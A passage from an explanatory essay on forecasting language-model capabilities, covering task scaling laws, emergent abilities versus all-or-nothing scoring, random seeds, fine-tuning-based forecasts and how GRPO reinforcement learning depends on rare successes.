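| 0.1% to 1% | 7.6 times | 3.9 times | 2.3 times |
| 1% to 10% | 32 times | 10 times | 4 times |
| 10% to 50% | 400 times | 55 times | 11 times |
| 0.1% to 50% | 98,000 times | 2,100 times | 99 times |
| 50% to 90% | 12,000 times | 530 times | 43 times |

The first tenfold improvement in success rate requires the least scaling. With a slope of 0.3, a model can go from 0.1% to 1% by growing less than fourfold, and a forecaster who extrapolated that pace would predict 50% success far too early.

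Computation grows even more. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, and developers usually increase both. If they increase both by the same factor, a model with 2,100 times the parameters requires about 4.5 million times the computation.

The starting rate matters much less than the slope. If the model succeeded in only 0.001% of attempts instead of 0.1%, reaching 50% at a slope of 0.3 would take 5.5 times as much growth. If the starting rate stayed at 0.1% but the slope were 0.2, it would take 46 times as much. A nonzero success rate alone is therefore very weak evidence of when a model will reach a capability threshold, because the forecast depends mainly on the slope, which takes at least two models to estimate.

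Measuring the slope is difficult when success is rare. A model a tenth of the size will succeed about once in 970,000 attempts if the slope is 0.3, and about once in 57,000 if it is 0.2. An evaluator who gives the smaller model 10,000 attempts will most likely see no successes in either case, and so won't be able to tell whether reaching the threshold takes a 2,100-fold or a 98,000-fold increase in scale.

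These figures describe models that differ only in scale. The models that companies release also differ in their training data and methods, which can change both c and a, so the growth factors cannot be converted directly into years.

### The first forecasts

Hu and colleagues tested the law on their two series of small models, one trained only on code and the other on code and other text. Each series had seven sizes, and they used the six smallest to predict the largest. The main benchmark was HumanEval, 164 programming problems graded automatically by running tests.

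Hu and colleagues fitted the law in two ways. A pooled fit averages success rates over all problems and draws one line through the averages. A per-task fit draws a line for each problem and averages the predictions. On many hard problems, the small models had too few successes to fit a line. For those problems, Hu and colleagues predicted the larger model's loss on a reference solution and converted it to a success rate, using the relationship between the two observed on easier problems.

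| Test | Observed | Pooled fit | Per-task fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code models | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text models | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The almost perfect match in the first row probably involved some luck. The same method was 3% too high on HumanEval with the other series of models, and 19% too high on Emoji Movie, where the pooled fit did better. The extrapolation was also short, since the target had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit. Because the target solved only 6% of HumanEval, the experiment is evidence that the law can predict one low success rate from others, but it did not test whether the same line continues to 50%.

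Two HumanEval problems show how much slopes can differ within one benchmark. On the easier one, success rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the harder one, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three succeeded in 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of attempts. A line through the first and last nonzero rates has a slope of about 0.85 for the easier problem and 0.38 for the harder one.

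Extending the harder problem's line gives a 50% success rate at about 260 billion parameters. Using the easier problem's slope instead gives 15 billion. Even the first figure is rough, because a rate of 0.06% is one success in 1,600 attempts. If the true rate were one in 5,000, the slope would be 0.51, and the model would reach 50% at about 70 billion parameters.

Averaging the problems together hides these differences. The average success rate on the two problems rose from 18% at 0.5 billion parameters to 40% at 1.5 billion. A single line through those averages predicts 80% at 19 billion parameters. Separate lines for the two problems predict 97% on the easier one and 16% on the harder one, for an average of 57%. The forecasts differ because most of the past improvement came from the easier problem, which has little room left to improve. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this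 with a statistical model from educational testing that gives each question its own difficulty.

### GPT-4's coding score

A few months before Hu and colleagues, OpenAI had published a forecast over a much greater distance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. OpenAI recorded the predictions before training had finished. The formula was

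−(average of ln P over the problems) = αC^(−k)

where C is training computation and α and k are positive constants.

OpenAI took the logarithm of each problem's success rate before averaging, which avoids part of the pooling error. If every problem follows the task scaling law with the same slope, the average logarithm follows it exactly, but the logarithm of the average generally doesn't. Averaging logarithms also gives hard problems more weight. On the two problems above, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average success rate is 40%, but its average logarithm corresponds to a success rate of 8%.

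To allow for different slopes, OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It plotted the results only for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that four of the other five predictions were almost as good, and that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

GPT-4 went on to solve 67% of HumanEval, so this forecast, unlike Hu and colleagues', reached a useful level of performance. This is good evidence that a developer who controls the training of a whole family of models can sometimes predict a high success rate from much lower ones. However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It could include a problem only if every model in the fit solved it at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI suggested that the law also holds for the excluded problems, but it had no way to check, and those are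 the problems where a forecaster most wants to know whether a success rate of zero is about to rise.

Success on an individual problem sometimes fell as the models grew, even though the averages improved smoothly. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell with model size until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted a further drop.

### Straight, slowing and accelerating curves

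The task scaling law predicts that ln(−ln P) falls in a straight line as ln N rises, and Hu and colleagues classify tasks by how their curves depart from that line. Progress is slowing relative to the law if the fall becomes gentler, and accelerating if it becomes steeper. Tasks that follow the law, slow down or accelerate all look alike on an ordinary chart of success against model size when success first becomes noticeable, so a forecaster has to plot ln(−ln P) against ln N to tell them apart.

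Hu and colleagues proved that tasks with several steps slow down. Suppose that all the steps have to succeed, and that each step's success rate follows the law with its own constants cᵢ and aᵢ. The success rates multiply, so

−ln P = Σ kᵢ, where kᵢ = cᵢN^(−aᵢ)

Differentiating ln(−ln P) with respect to ln N shows that the slope at any point is

Σ aᵢkᵢ / Σ kᵢ

This is an average of the steps' slopes, weighted by each step's share of the remaining loss. As the model grows, the losses from the fast-improving steps shrink to almost nothing and the slowest-improving step makes up more and more of what is left, so the average falls towards that step's slope. Differentiating again shows that the slope falls at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the aᵢ. A variance can't be negative, so the curve never accelerates, and it stays straight only if all the steps improve equally fast.

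A task might have two steps that contribute equally to the loss at first, one with a slope of 0.4 and the other with a slope of 0.2. If the success rate starts at 0.1%, the measured slope is 0.3, and the law predicts 50% success once the model is 2,100 times its original size. The true success rate at that size is only 40%, and it reaches 50% only at about 6,800 times the original size. The same reasoning applies to the tokens of a single answer, so forecasts that assume all steps or tokens improve at the same rate tend to be too early.

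Acceleration requires a different explanation. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several internal mechanisms, or circuits, that can each solve the task, and that its success rate is that of its best circuit. Each circuit gives a straight line, and the model follows the lowest line at each size. The resulting curve can only become steeper, because steeper lines eventually fall below shallower ones.

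For example, suppose that one circuit starts with a success rate of 0.1% and has a slope of 0.1. A second starts at two in a billion, too low for any practical amount of sampling to detect, and has a slope of 0.5. The second circuit overtakes the first only when the model reaches about 14 times its original size, where the success rate is still 0.5%. A forecast based on measurements up to that point would predict a 50% success rate at nearly ten billion times the original size, but the model would reach it at about 830 times.

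Hu and colleagues found accelerating curves on five of their eight tasks with unusual patterns, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015! after seeing four examples. The other three tasks had too few nonzero success rates to determine the curve's shape. Each task had only 20 questions.

A curve based on two circuits matched the measurements better than a straight line. This is weak support for the explanation, because the curve has four adjustable constants instead of two, and Hu and colleagues had at most seven model sizes to fit. They call their validation superficial and say they only fitted these tasks and did not predict them. The acceleration itself is better supported than the explanation, and it means that a shallow slope at low success rates does not always justify a late forecast.

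### Predicting through the loss or directly

Most forecasters can't run 100,000 attempts per question, so many make a two-stage forecast instead. They predict loss from training computation, then convert the loss to a benchmark score using a second curve, often S-shaped. This approach is attractive because loss is easy to measure even for models too small to solve anything.

The second stage, converting loss into ability, is harder than the first. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models with the same loss have similar abilities when trained on the same mix of data, even if their sizes or architectures differ. But the relationship between loss and ability varied greatly from task to task, and on some tasks lower loss did not always bring a better score. A forecaster therefore needs a separate conversion for each task, and may have to redo it when the training data changes.

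Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that models place on wrong options. If a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 20% to 30%, its loss falls, but it still chooses wrongly if the probability of one wrong option rises to 35%.

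The alternative is to predict the score from computation in one step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, using models of up to 17 billion parameters. Their formula is −ln Q = A/C^α, where Q is the benchmark score, C is computation, and A and α are constants. This is the task scaling law applied to a whole benchmark, with computation in place of parameters. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that random guessing counts as zero.

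Krajewski and colleagues compared the methods on models trained with up to 6.7 times the computation of the largest model in the fit. The direct formula had an average error of 2.0% of the true score, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. They think small errors in predicting the loss grow when the second curve converts loss to accuracy. A closer fit to the small models did not always produce a better forecast. On one science benchmark, a two-stage curve fitted them better than one of the direct curves did, but predicted the larger models worse.

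The direct formula did less well on tasks where a model has to write its own answer. In a separate set of results for twelve benchmarks, its average error was 4.7%, but its error was 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on LBPP, a coding benchmark. A more flexible formula that allows one bend in the curve did about equally well overall and roughly halved the error on LBPP.

These results provide little evidence about very low success rates, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve only to models that scored at least five percentage points above chance. Lower scores were too noisy to use. The researchers also found that forecasts became reliable only once the models in the fit had passed a certain amount of computation, which varied by task. When they trained models on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance at every amount of computation tested.

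### Finding a signal when scores are near zero

A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to parts of a good solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts pass@k from the probability each model gave to a reference solution. The formula's constants were stable even when the fitted models used about 100,000 times less compute than the target model. When compute was the predictor instead, the constants stabilised only once the fit included models within a factor of 30 to 300 of the target's compute. Despite this difference in stability, the two predictors gave about equally accurate forecasts.

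In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extract more detail from expert solutions. They feed each solution through the model and check, at each token, how the model ranked the expert's choice and how certain its prediction was. They combine these measurements in 80 ways, some of which, for example, give more weight to rare tokens or to tokens where the prediction is uncertain. For each benchmark, they select the combination that best predicts its own later values within the early part of training.

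They tested this on a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They used versions of the model saved early in training to predict its final accuracy after about 18 times as much training. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when forecasting from loss and 5.5 when forecasting from computation.

Results varied a lot around this average. The new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On one of the others, its error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the loss-based forecast. Patel and colleagues also applied their measurements to harder reasoning tests. The measurements followed smooth curves there, but they did not test whether those curves predict final accuracy. They also did not test whether the method works from one model size to another, which forecasting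 from scaling requires.

Another way to get a signal from a weak model is to give it hints. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) varies the strength of the hints and fits a single formula to accuracy as a function of model scale and hint strength. Setting hint strength to zero then gives a forecast for the original benchmark. This works even when the small models score zero without hints, whereas an ordinary scaling law fitted to their unaided scores predicts too much progress. The forecast depends on hints having a similar effect on small and large models.

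### Letting a neural network choose the curve

All the methods so far use a formula chosen in advance. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026, a different group from the one that derived the task scaling law) instead trained a neural network to make the forecasts. It learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to one billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. The network predicts the scores for the rest of a new run from the scores in its first fifth and the model's probabilities on individual tokens.

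The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for an S-shaped curve that converts loss to accuracy, even though the curve used the true future loss and the network did not. About 90% of the improvement came from learning the shapes of past score curves, and the rest from the token probabilities.

The fixed formulas' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models. The network also gives a range for each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. But Hu, Pan and colleagues tested only classification tasks, and a network that learns from past curves can't be expected to predict an acceleration unlike any it was trained on.

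### How far ahead these forecasts reach

Forecasting from a success rate of 0.1% requires extrapolating much further than any of these tests did. Krajewski and colleagues predicted the performance of models with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those in the fit, and Patel and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of about 18. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that forecasts from computation were reliable up to a factor of about 100. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance across a factor of at least 1,000, but only after removing the hardest problems. At a slope of 0.3, going from 0.1% to 50% takes 4.5 million times as much computation if data and parameters grow together.

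The distance is shorter when the model already succeeds in 10% of attempts. Reaching 50% then takes about 3,000 times as much computation at a slope of 0.3, and about 120 times at a slope of 0.5. The slope is also easier to measure, because a somewhat smaller model will succeed often enough to provide a second point. A forecaster can start measuring the slope when the first rare successes appear, but should expect to revise the predicted date considerably as the success rate rises.

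## Do abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make them look sudden?

A forecaster can measure a slope only once models succeed some of the time. Some researchers think that certain abilities are missing from small models and appear only when models reach a certain size. If so, scores for those abilities would stay at zero until the abilities appeared, and forecasters would have no warning from them.

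### Abilities that small models seem to lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. They collected dozens of examples from published results. In a typical example, the score stays near zero or the level of random guessing while models grow by several powers of ten, then climbs well above that level.

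For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

Another is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. OpenAI's researchers thought GPT-3's architecture or training might be the cause, and proposed training a model that processes text in both directions. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind as GPT-3, later did better than guessing when scaled up to 540 billion parameters. That version used nearly nine times as much training computation as the next smaller one. OpenAI's researchers could not have told from the flat scores that more scaling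 would be enough.

If Wei and colleagues are right, forecasters can't tell from a score of zero whether the next model will solve the task or no model will for many years. This matters most for dangerous abilities, because people want to prepare safeguards before models have them.

### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. (Schaeffer also led the later work on why repeated attempts follow a power law.) Exact-match scoring counts an answer as right only if every token in it is right. If a model gets each of L tokens right with probability q, and the tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability q^L. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

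| Accuracy per token | Tokens right on average | Exact-match success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

On a ten-token answer, a model family's exact-match score hardly changes as its per-token accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 70%. A further rise from 70% to 90% takes the score from about 3% to 35%. An exact match requires every token to be correct, so the per-token probabilities multiply. The task scaling law is based on the same multiplication.

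Small test sets make the jump look sharper. If a test has 100 questions and an answer counts only when all ten of its tokens are correct, a model with 50% accuracy per token has a 91% chance of scoring zero, and a model with 60% accuracy has a 55% chance. Researchers who scored each token instead would have 1,000 results and could easily tell the two models apart.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by asking four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. The same outputs improved gradually when scored by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. With more test questions, the researchers also found that even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than chance would explain. Scores that had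 looked like zero were low success rates, as Hu and colleagues later found on other tasks with PassUntil.

Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, which the formula predicts. The examples Wei and colleagues collected fit this pattern. GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters for three-digit sums but 175 billion for sums with four or five digits.

Arithmetic was one of many claimed cases, so Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two of the 39 scoring methods, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, which are both all-or-nothing. This figure would be more persuasive if we also knew what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two methods, since methods that are used more often will produce more jumps of every kind.

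Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. They got a similar jump when they had models classify several handwritten characters in a row and counted only the sets with no mistakes. These experiments show that scoring can produce a jump, but not which of the jumps in language models came about this way.

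Accuracy per token is also an imperfect guide to exact-match success, because errors are not independent. Suppose a model always gets three digits of a four-digit answer right and guesses the fourth. Its accuracy per digit is 77.5%, which would give a success rate of 36% (0.775 to the fourth power) if errors were independent, but its true success rate is 10%. Digits also differ in difficulty in multiplication, where the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors and is much easier to find than the middle ones. A model could therefore gain a lot of partial credit from the easy digits while making no progress on the hard ones.

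### Whether a smooth score helps a forecaster

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepted that some tasks improve smoothly under a finer score but still thought emergence mattered. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and of little use to the person asking.

Wei thought a substitute metric that improves smoothly would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict when models will get the whole answer right, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. In 2022, he and his colleagues had measured the loss on correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were flat, but the researchers could not use it to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

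In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model gaining an ability to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to almost certain. A coach who measured the height of the jumps could see that success was approaching. For many real tasks, however, Barak thinks we don't know what to measure. A long chain of reasoning succeeds only if every step does, and we may not know what the steps are until someone has solved the task. So even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not reveal which new tasks it will solve.

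Some evidence of the kind Wei wanted now exists. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on most HumanEval problems, and Hu and colleagues made predictions with PassUntil. Both forecast success on whole answers, although both relied on small models that already succeeded occasionally, either on the same problems or on others. Patel and colleagues describe another result, from DataDecide, a project in which researchers trained small models on 25 collections of text. Smooth scores based on probabilities made the results on five benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target computation. But the researchers wanted to choose between collections of training text, and predicting which of two models will be better is easier than predicting how good either will be.

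*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, raises the question of whether an ability that looks sudden on one metric and gradual on another should still count as emergent. Forecasters don't need to settle this, but they do need to know whether anyone had the gradual score, and a reliable way to convert it into a success rate, before the jump.

Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. Wei gives the example of converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling, where the loss bends sharply at a certain model size and other scores that give partial credit rise at the same point. He also redrew the GPT-3 arithmetic results with a linear axis for model size instead of a logarithmic one, and the jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there.

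### Why multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast

Multiple-choice scores are among the hardest to forecast. Errors that multiply over a long answer cannot explain a jump in these scores, because each answer is a single choice. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* traces the forecasting difficulty to the steps between a model's loss and its score.

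The calculation starts from the loss on the right option, which depends on the probability of that option among everything the model could have written. The evaluator converts this loss to a probability, then divides it by the total probability of all the options, so that the options' probabilities add up to 100%. The model scores a point if the right option has the highest probability.

The researchers checked how closely the result of each scoring step tracked training computation, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the loss had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options reduced that share to about 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

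The division does the most damage because it makes the score depend on the wrong options, any of which can receive more probability than the right one. Larger models tended to give more probability to both the right and the wrong options, perhaps because they had learned what a plausible answer looks like. For any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several powers of ten.

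These variations don't average out over a benchmark, because the score on each question depends on its strongest wrong option. The researchers suggest forecasting every wrong option on every question separately, but they did not establish whether this would work. The usual two-stage forecast is cruder. Krajewski and colleagues describe how Meta's developers forecast Llama 3's multiple-choice results this way, starting from the loss on the right option.

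Guessing also hides the first signs of progress. On a test with four options per question, a model that can answer 4% of the questions and guesses the rest scores 28% on average, compared with 25% for a model that guesses every answer. The standard error on 100 questions is more than four points, so a test of that length can't reliably tell the two apart. The difference would reach two standard errors only with more than 800 questions. Without options to guess from, the first model would get about four of the same 100 questions right and the second none.

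### Abilities that begin at a certain loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides some of the best evidence for real breaks. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss instead of model size, models of different sizes fell on the same curve.

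On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems. Du and colleagues think scores on these tests rose later because the tests are harder.

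They also checked whether smoother metrics would remove the break on MMLU and C-Eval. The average probability of the right option stayed flat until the same loss. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities for all the options, improved earlier, but it got no better than 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of the four options a probability of 25%. The models were becoming less confident without getting better at picking the right answer.

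This weakens one of the arguments against emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that several of LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which they took as a sign of gradual improvement. Some of that improvement could have been the same loss of misplaced confidence.

The evidence for a break is weaker on GSM8K, where Du and colleagues measured only exact-match accuracy. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues later gave much smaller models many attempts at GSM8K problems and found success rates that rose smoothly with scale. So at least part of the flat stretch may have been success rates too low to detect with one attempt per problem.

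Developers can predict when a future model's loss will reach a given threshold, but they have to know the threshold first. Du and colleagues found the 2.2 figure only by training models that went past it. The figure also doesn't apply to other model families, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits text into tokens. Du and colleagues warn that there may be no further thresholds of this kind at larger scales.

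### Lucky and unlucky training runs

A number called the seed determines the random starting values of a model's parameters and the random order of its training data. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't see how much the seed matters.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

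Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers retrained only part of a small one. They reset the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, to random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the models scored near zero and the others 25% or more. A version three times as large scored around 25% or higher every time.

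The models near zero gave no valid answers because they had not learned the format, so this split reflects learning to take a multiple-choice test more than learning the subjects. Resetting a few layers is also different from training a model from scratch. Still, the loss on the training text varied smoothly across the 80 models, with no sign of two groups, so a break like this can go unnoticed in the overall loss.

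The average success rate across training runs may not match the rate of any individual model. If 30 out of 100 runs learn a task perfectly and the other 70 never succeed at it, the average is 30%, but each model's rate is either 0% or 100%. A developer who trains one model needs to know the chance that it will learn the task and how well it will perform if it does. When a single trained model succeeds in 30% of repeated attempts at a task, however, 30% is that model's own success rate.

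Chance can also make gradual change look sudden. Suppose a small model has a 30% chance of learning a task during training and a large one has a 60% chance. If a developer trains one of each, there is a 42% chance that only the large one learns the task, which looks like emergence. There is also a 12% chance that only the small one does, which looks like scaling made things worse. Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy on one of their tasks fell over some ranges of model size. The average among successful runs kept rising, so overall accuracy fell because fewer runs succeeded.

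*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear during training. It uses Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size and many saved versions of each model. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that it had already seen once. Some of the smallest models never learned it. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

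In the run shown in detail, the probability of the correct next number stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next, 1,000 steps later in a run of 143,000. The jump is hard to attribute to scoring, because the answer is a single token and its probability is a continuous measure.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier tokens it draws on when predicting the next one. Just before a jump, the relevant heads spread their attention fairly evenly, and just after it, they focused on the tokens that mattered, such as the one to copy. When the researchers copied the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the earlier version of the model, that version immediately gained most of the ability.

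The models were small and the tasks very simple, and a jump during one model's training differs from a jump between model sizes. Across sizes, the change was more gradual, as more of the seeds succeeded and did so earlier. If a hard task requires many such pieces, each piece could arrive suddenly while the success rate on a broad benchmark rises smoothly.

### Forecasting an ability from models that don't have it

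In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast a jump using only models that still scored near chance. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model. With more examples, the ability appeared in even weaker models.

The researchers took versions of OpenLLaMA 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training, and fine-tuned each one on varying numbers of examples. For each number of examples, they estimated the loss at which scores began to rise. They then fitted a curve to those estimates and extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, to forecast the loss at which scores would rise without fine-tuning. They checked this forecast against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

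The forecasts were accurate to within 0.1 units of loss on all four benchmarks. Snell and colleagues then removed the most advanced versions from the fit to see how early they could have forecast successfully. The table shows how far ahead this was, as a ratio of training compute.

| Benchmark | Computation needed for the ability, relative to the largest model in the fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 4.3 times |
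| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

For comparison, the increase that brought success on Word in Context was nearly ninefold. The method was also somewhat inconsistent near its limit. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed even though an earlier one, based on weaker models, had succeeded.

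Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark with 5,000 test problems. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved two problems (0.04%), and the 70-billion-parameter model solved eight (0.16%). Snell and colleagues treated all three scores as roughly zero. Using fine-tuning, they predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this without a larger model trained on the same data.

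The alternative is to extrapolate directly from the tiny scores. A task scaling law drawn through the scores of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models gives a success rate of about 0.5% at 325 billion parameters. The line is very uncertain, since two models with equal true success rates would split ten successes at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time. The line also estimates the success rate at a given model size, whereas Snell and colleagues were forecasting where the score starts to climb. Their forecast doesn't show how much further a model must grow to become useful.

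Their method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills that fine-tuning on one task might not bring out. They also don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already had or speeds up the learning of a new one.

### What a first success adds

The two sides of the debate disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2022 that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual improvement as emergence, and that better training data could make an ability appear in smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly don't rule out emergent abilities in language models, and say that some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to. They also accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and that human judgements of quality may have thresholds.

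One genuine success on a task that can't be guessed is much more informative to a forecaster than a long run of failures. The success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes, whereas a hundred straight failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 3%. Even if one model can't do a task, another model of the same size trained from a different seed might be able to.

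A low score may not be evidence of ability on a task where a model can guess. Snell and colleagues note that a model can score 2.6% on GSM8K by giving the most common answer in the training set to every question. A model could therefore go from zero to 2% on that benchmark just by learning which numbers come up often.

Forecasters can also look much further ahead when they have genuine successes to extrapolate from. Starting from models that scored near the level of guessing, Snell and colleagues could forecast across at most about a fourfold increase in computation. They contrast this with OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which covered a 1,000-fold increase using models that already succeeded occasionally. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different and OpenAI left out the hardest problems. The longer forecast can miss a later acceleration if a better way of solving the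 task is still too weak to affect the success rate.

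## Can training turn a rare success into a common one?

The forecasts so far assume that developers raise a success rate by training a larger model. They can also train an existing model further with reinforcement learning. When a computer can check the answers, the model can learn without worked solutions. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### How training uses a group of attempts

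A common algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts, for example 16.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The result is called the attempt's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative advantage become less likely. A larger advantage produces a larger adjustment.

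If one of the 16 attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625. The successful attempt has an advantage of about 0.94, and each failed attempt has an advantage of about −0.06. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A lone success in 16 attempts then gets an advantage of about 3.9 instead of 0.94. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not help when every attempt in a group fails, because each advantage is zero before the division.

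A model therefore learns to solve a hard problem only from groups with at least one success. If the per-task success rate is p, all n attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^n. A training run with G groups should then include, on average,

G[1 − (1 − p)^n]

groups with a success. For 10,000 groups of 16 attempts, this gives:

| Success rate before training | Expected groups with a success |
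|---|---|
| 10% | 8,147 |
| 1% | 1,485 |
| 0.1% | 159 |
| 0.01% | 16 |
| 0.001% | 1.6 |

At a rate of 0.001%, there is a 20% chance that all 160,000 attempts fail.

When successes are rare, the expected number of groups with at least one success is close to the total number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, so a rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many attempts to reach the same count. Group size matters more when groups often contain several successes. At a success rate of 1%, for instance, dividing 160,000 attempts into groups of 256 instead of 16 reduces the expected count from 1,485 to 577.

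### How many successful groups a model needs

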